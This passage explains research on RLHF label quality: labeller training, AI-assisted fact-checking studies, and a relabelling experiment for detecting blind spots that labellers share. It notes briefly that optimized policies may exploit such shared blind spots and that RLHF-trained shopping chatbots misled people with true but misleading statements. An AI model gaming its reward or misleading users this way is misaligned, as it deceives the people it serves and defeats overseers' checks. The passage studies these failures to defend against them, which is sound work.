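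Teaching people how to judge can also improve labels, but only if they learn a suitable standard. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compared reward functions learned from trained and untrained labellers. Teaching people to judge behaviour by how far it fell short of the best possible led to near-optimal policies more often, while teaching them to add up the reward earned along the way gave comparatively poor results.

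#### Help from another model

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Individual raters were right 75.1 percent of the time. A majority vote raised this to 80.6 percent, which suggests that many of the remaining errors came from several raters misjudging the same sentence.

The researchers then gave raters an AI assistant for the sentences on which the assistant was least confident. Showing only its search results and selected quotations raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the assistant's verdict was right, and did not lower accuracy when the verdict was wrong. Adding its reasoning and verdict led raters to repeat its mistakes. After raters had more practice, even the quotations no longer helped.

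Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found the same danger across eight datasets. On questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, groups of three unassisted raters were right 36.7 percent of the time, compared with only 20.6 percent for groups that saw Sonnet's three best answers, with reasons. If the assistant resembles the policy, this kind of help could give labellers a blind spot they didn't have before. Neither team trained reward models on the labels, so their results don't show whether a policy would have improved.

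### Relabelling the same samples

To identify a shared blind spot, an experimenter has to change the judge and keep everything else the same:

1. Take the pairs of answers behind the latest reward model and have a stronger judge label them without seeing the original labels.
2. Train a second reward model on the new labels, from the same checkpoint and with the same settings.
3. Train one policy against each reward model, beginning from the same starting policy and using the same KL reference.
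4. Compare the two policies at equal KL distance, using a third judge who supplied neither set of labels.

Both reward models were trained on the same answers, so better coverage can't explain a difference between the policies. The number of labels and the size of the reward model can't explain it either. In the numerical example, a judge who preferred correct answers to persuasive ones 90 percent of the time would raise the share of correct answers from 43 percent to more than 99 percent.

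A stronger judge may also make fewer random mistakes, which would help even if the original labellers had no mistake in common. To separate the two effects, the experimenter could collect votes from several of the original labellers on each pair and train a third reward model on the majority labels. If the majority labels also close the gap, the problem was mostly random error. If only the stronger judge's labels close it, the original labellers probably shared a mistake.

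*RLTHF* (2025) reports an experiment that looks similar. The researchers reversed about a quarter of the human labels in one dataset, and the trained policy's win rate over its starting point rose from 51.0 to 55.7 percent. But they chose which labels to reverse using a reward model trained on those same labels. This method can correct scattered mistakes, but it would not remove a bias that most labellers share.

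Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet and Gemini shared more errors with each other than either shared with people, so a second language-model judge may not be very independent of the first. A judge who only checks facts can also miss harm. After RLHF, the shopping chatbots in *Machine Bullshit* (2025) harmed people's decisions most with statements that were true but misleading.

The stronger judge may need to be considerably more accurate, too. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which judges with at most 81 percent accuracy made a policy worse than it was at the start, while judges with at least 92 percent accuracy improved it. These thresholds may differ for other tasks, but the human majority vote in Jain and colleagues' study was slightly less than 81 percent accurate.

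A smaller first step is to have the stronger judge relabel a few hundred pairs from the starting policy and a few hundred from the optimized one. If it disagrees with the original labellers much more often about the optimized policy's answers, the policy may have found a weakness those labellers share. Disagreement alone doesn't prove that the mistakes affected training, though. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) added software tests that caught a quarter of the wrong programs the old tests had accepted, but policies trained with the new tests did not do detectably better on unseen tasks. Their training reward was lower only because the tests were stricter.
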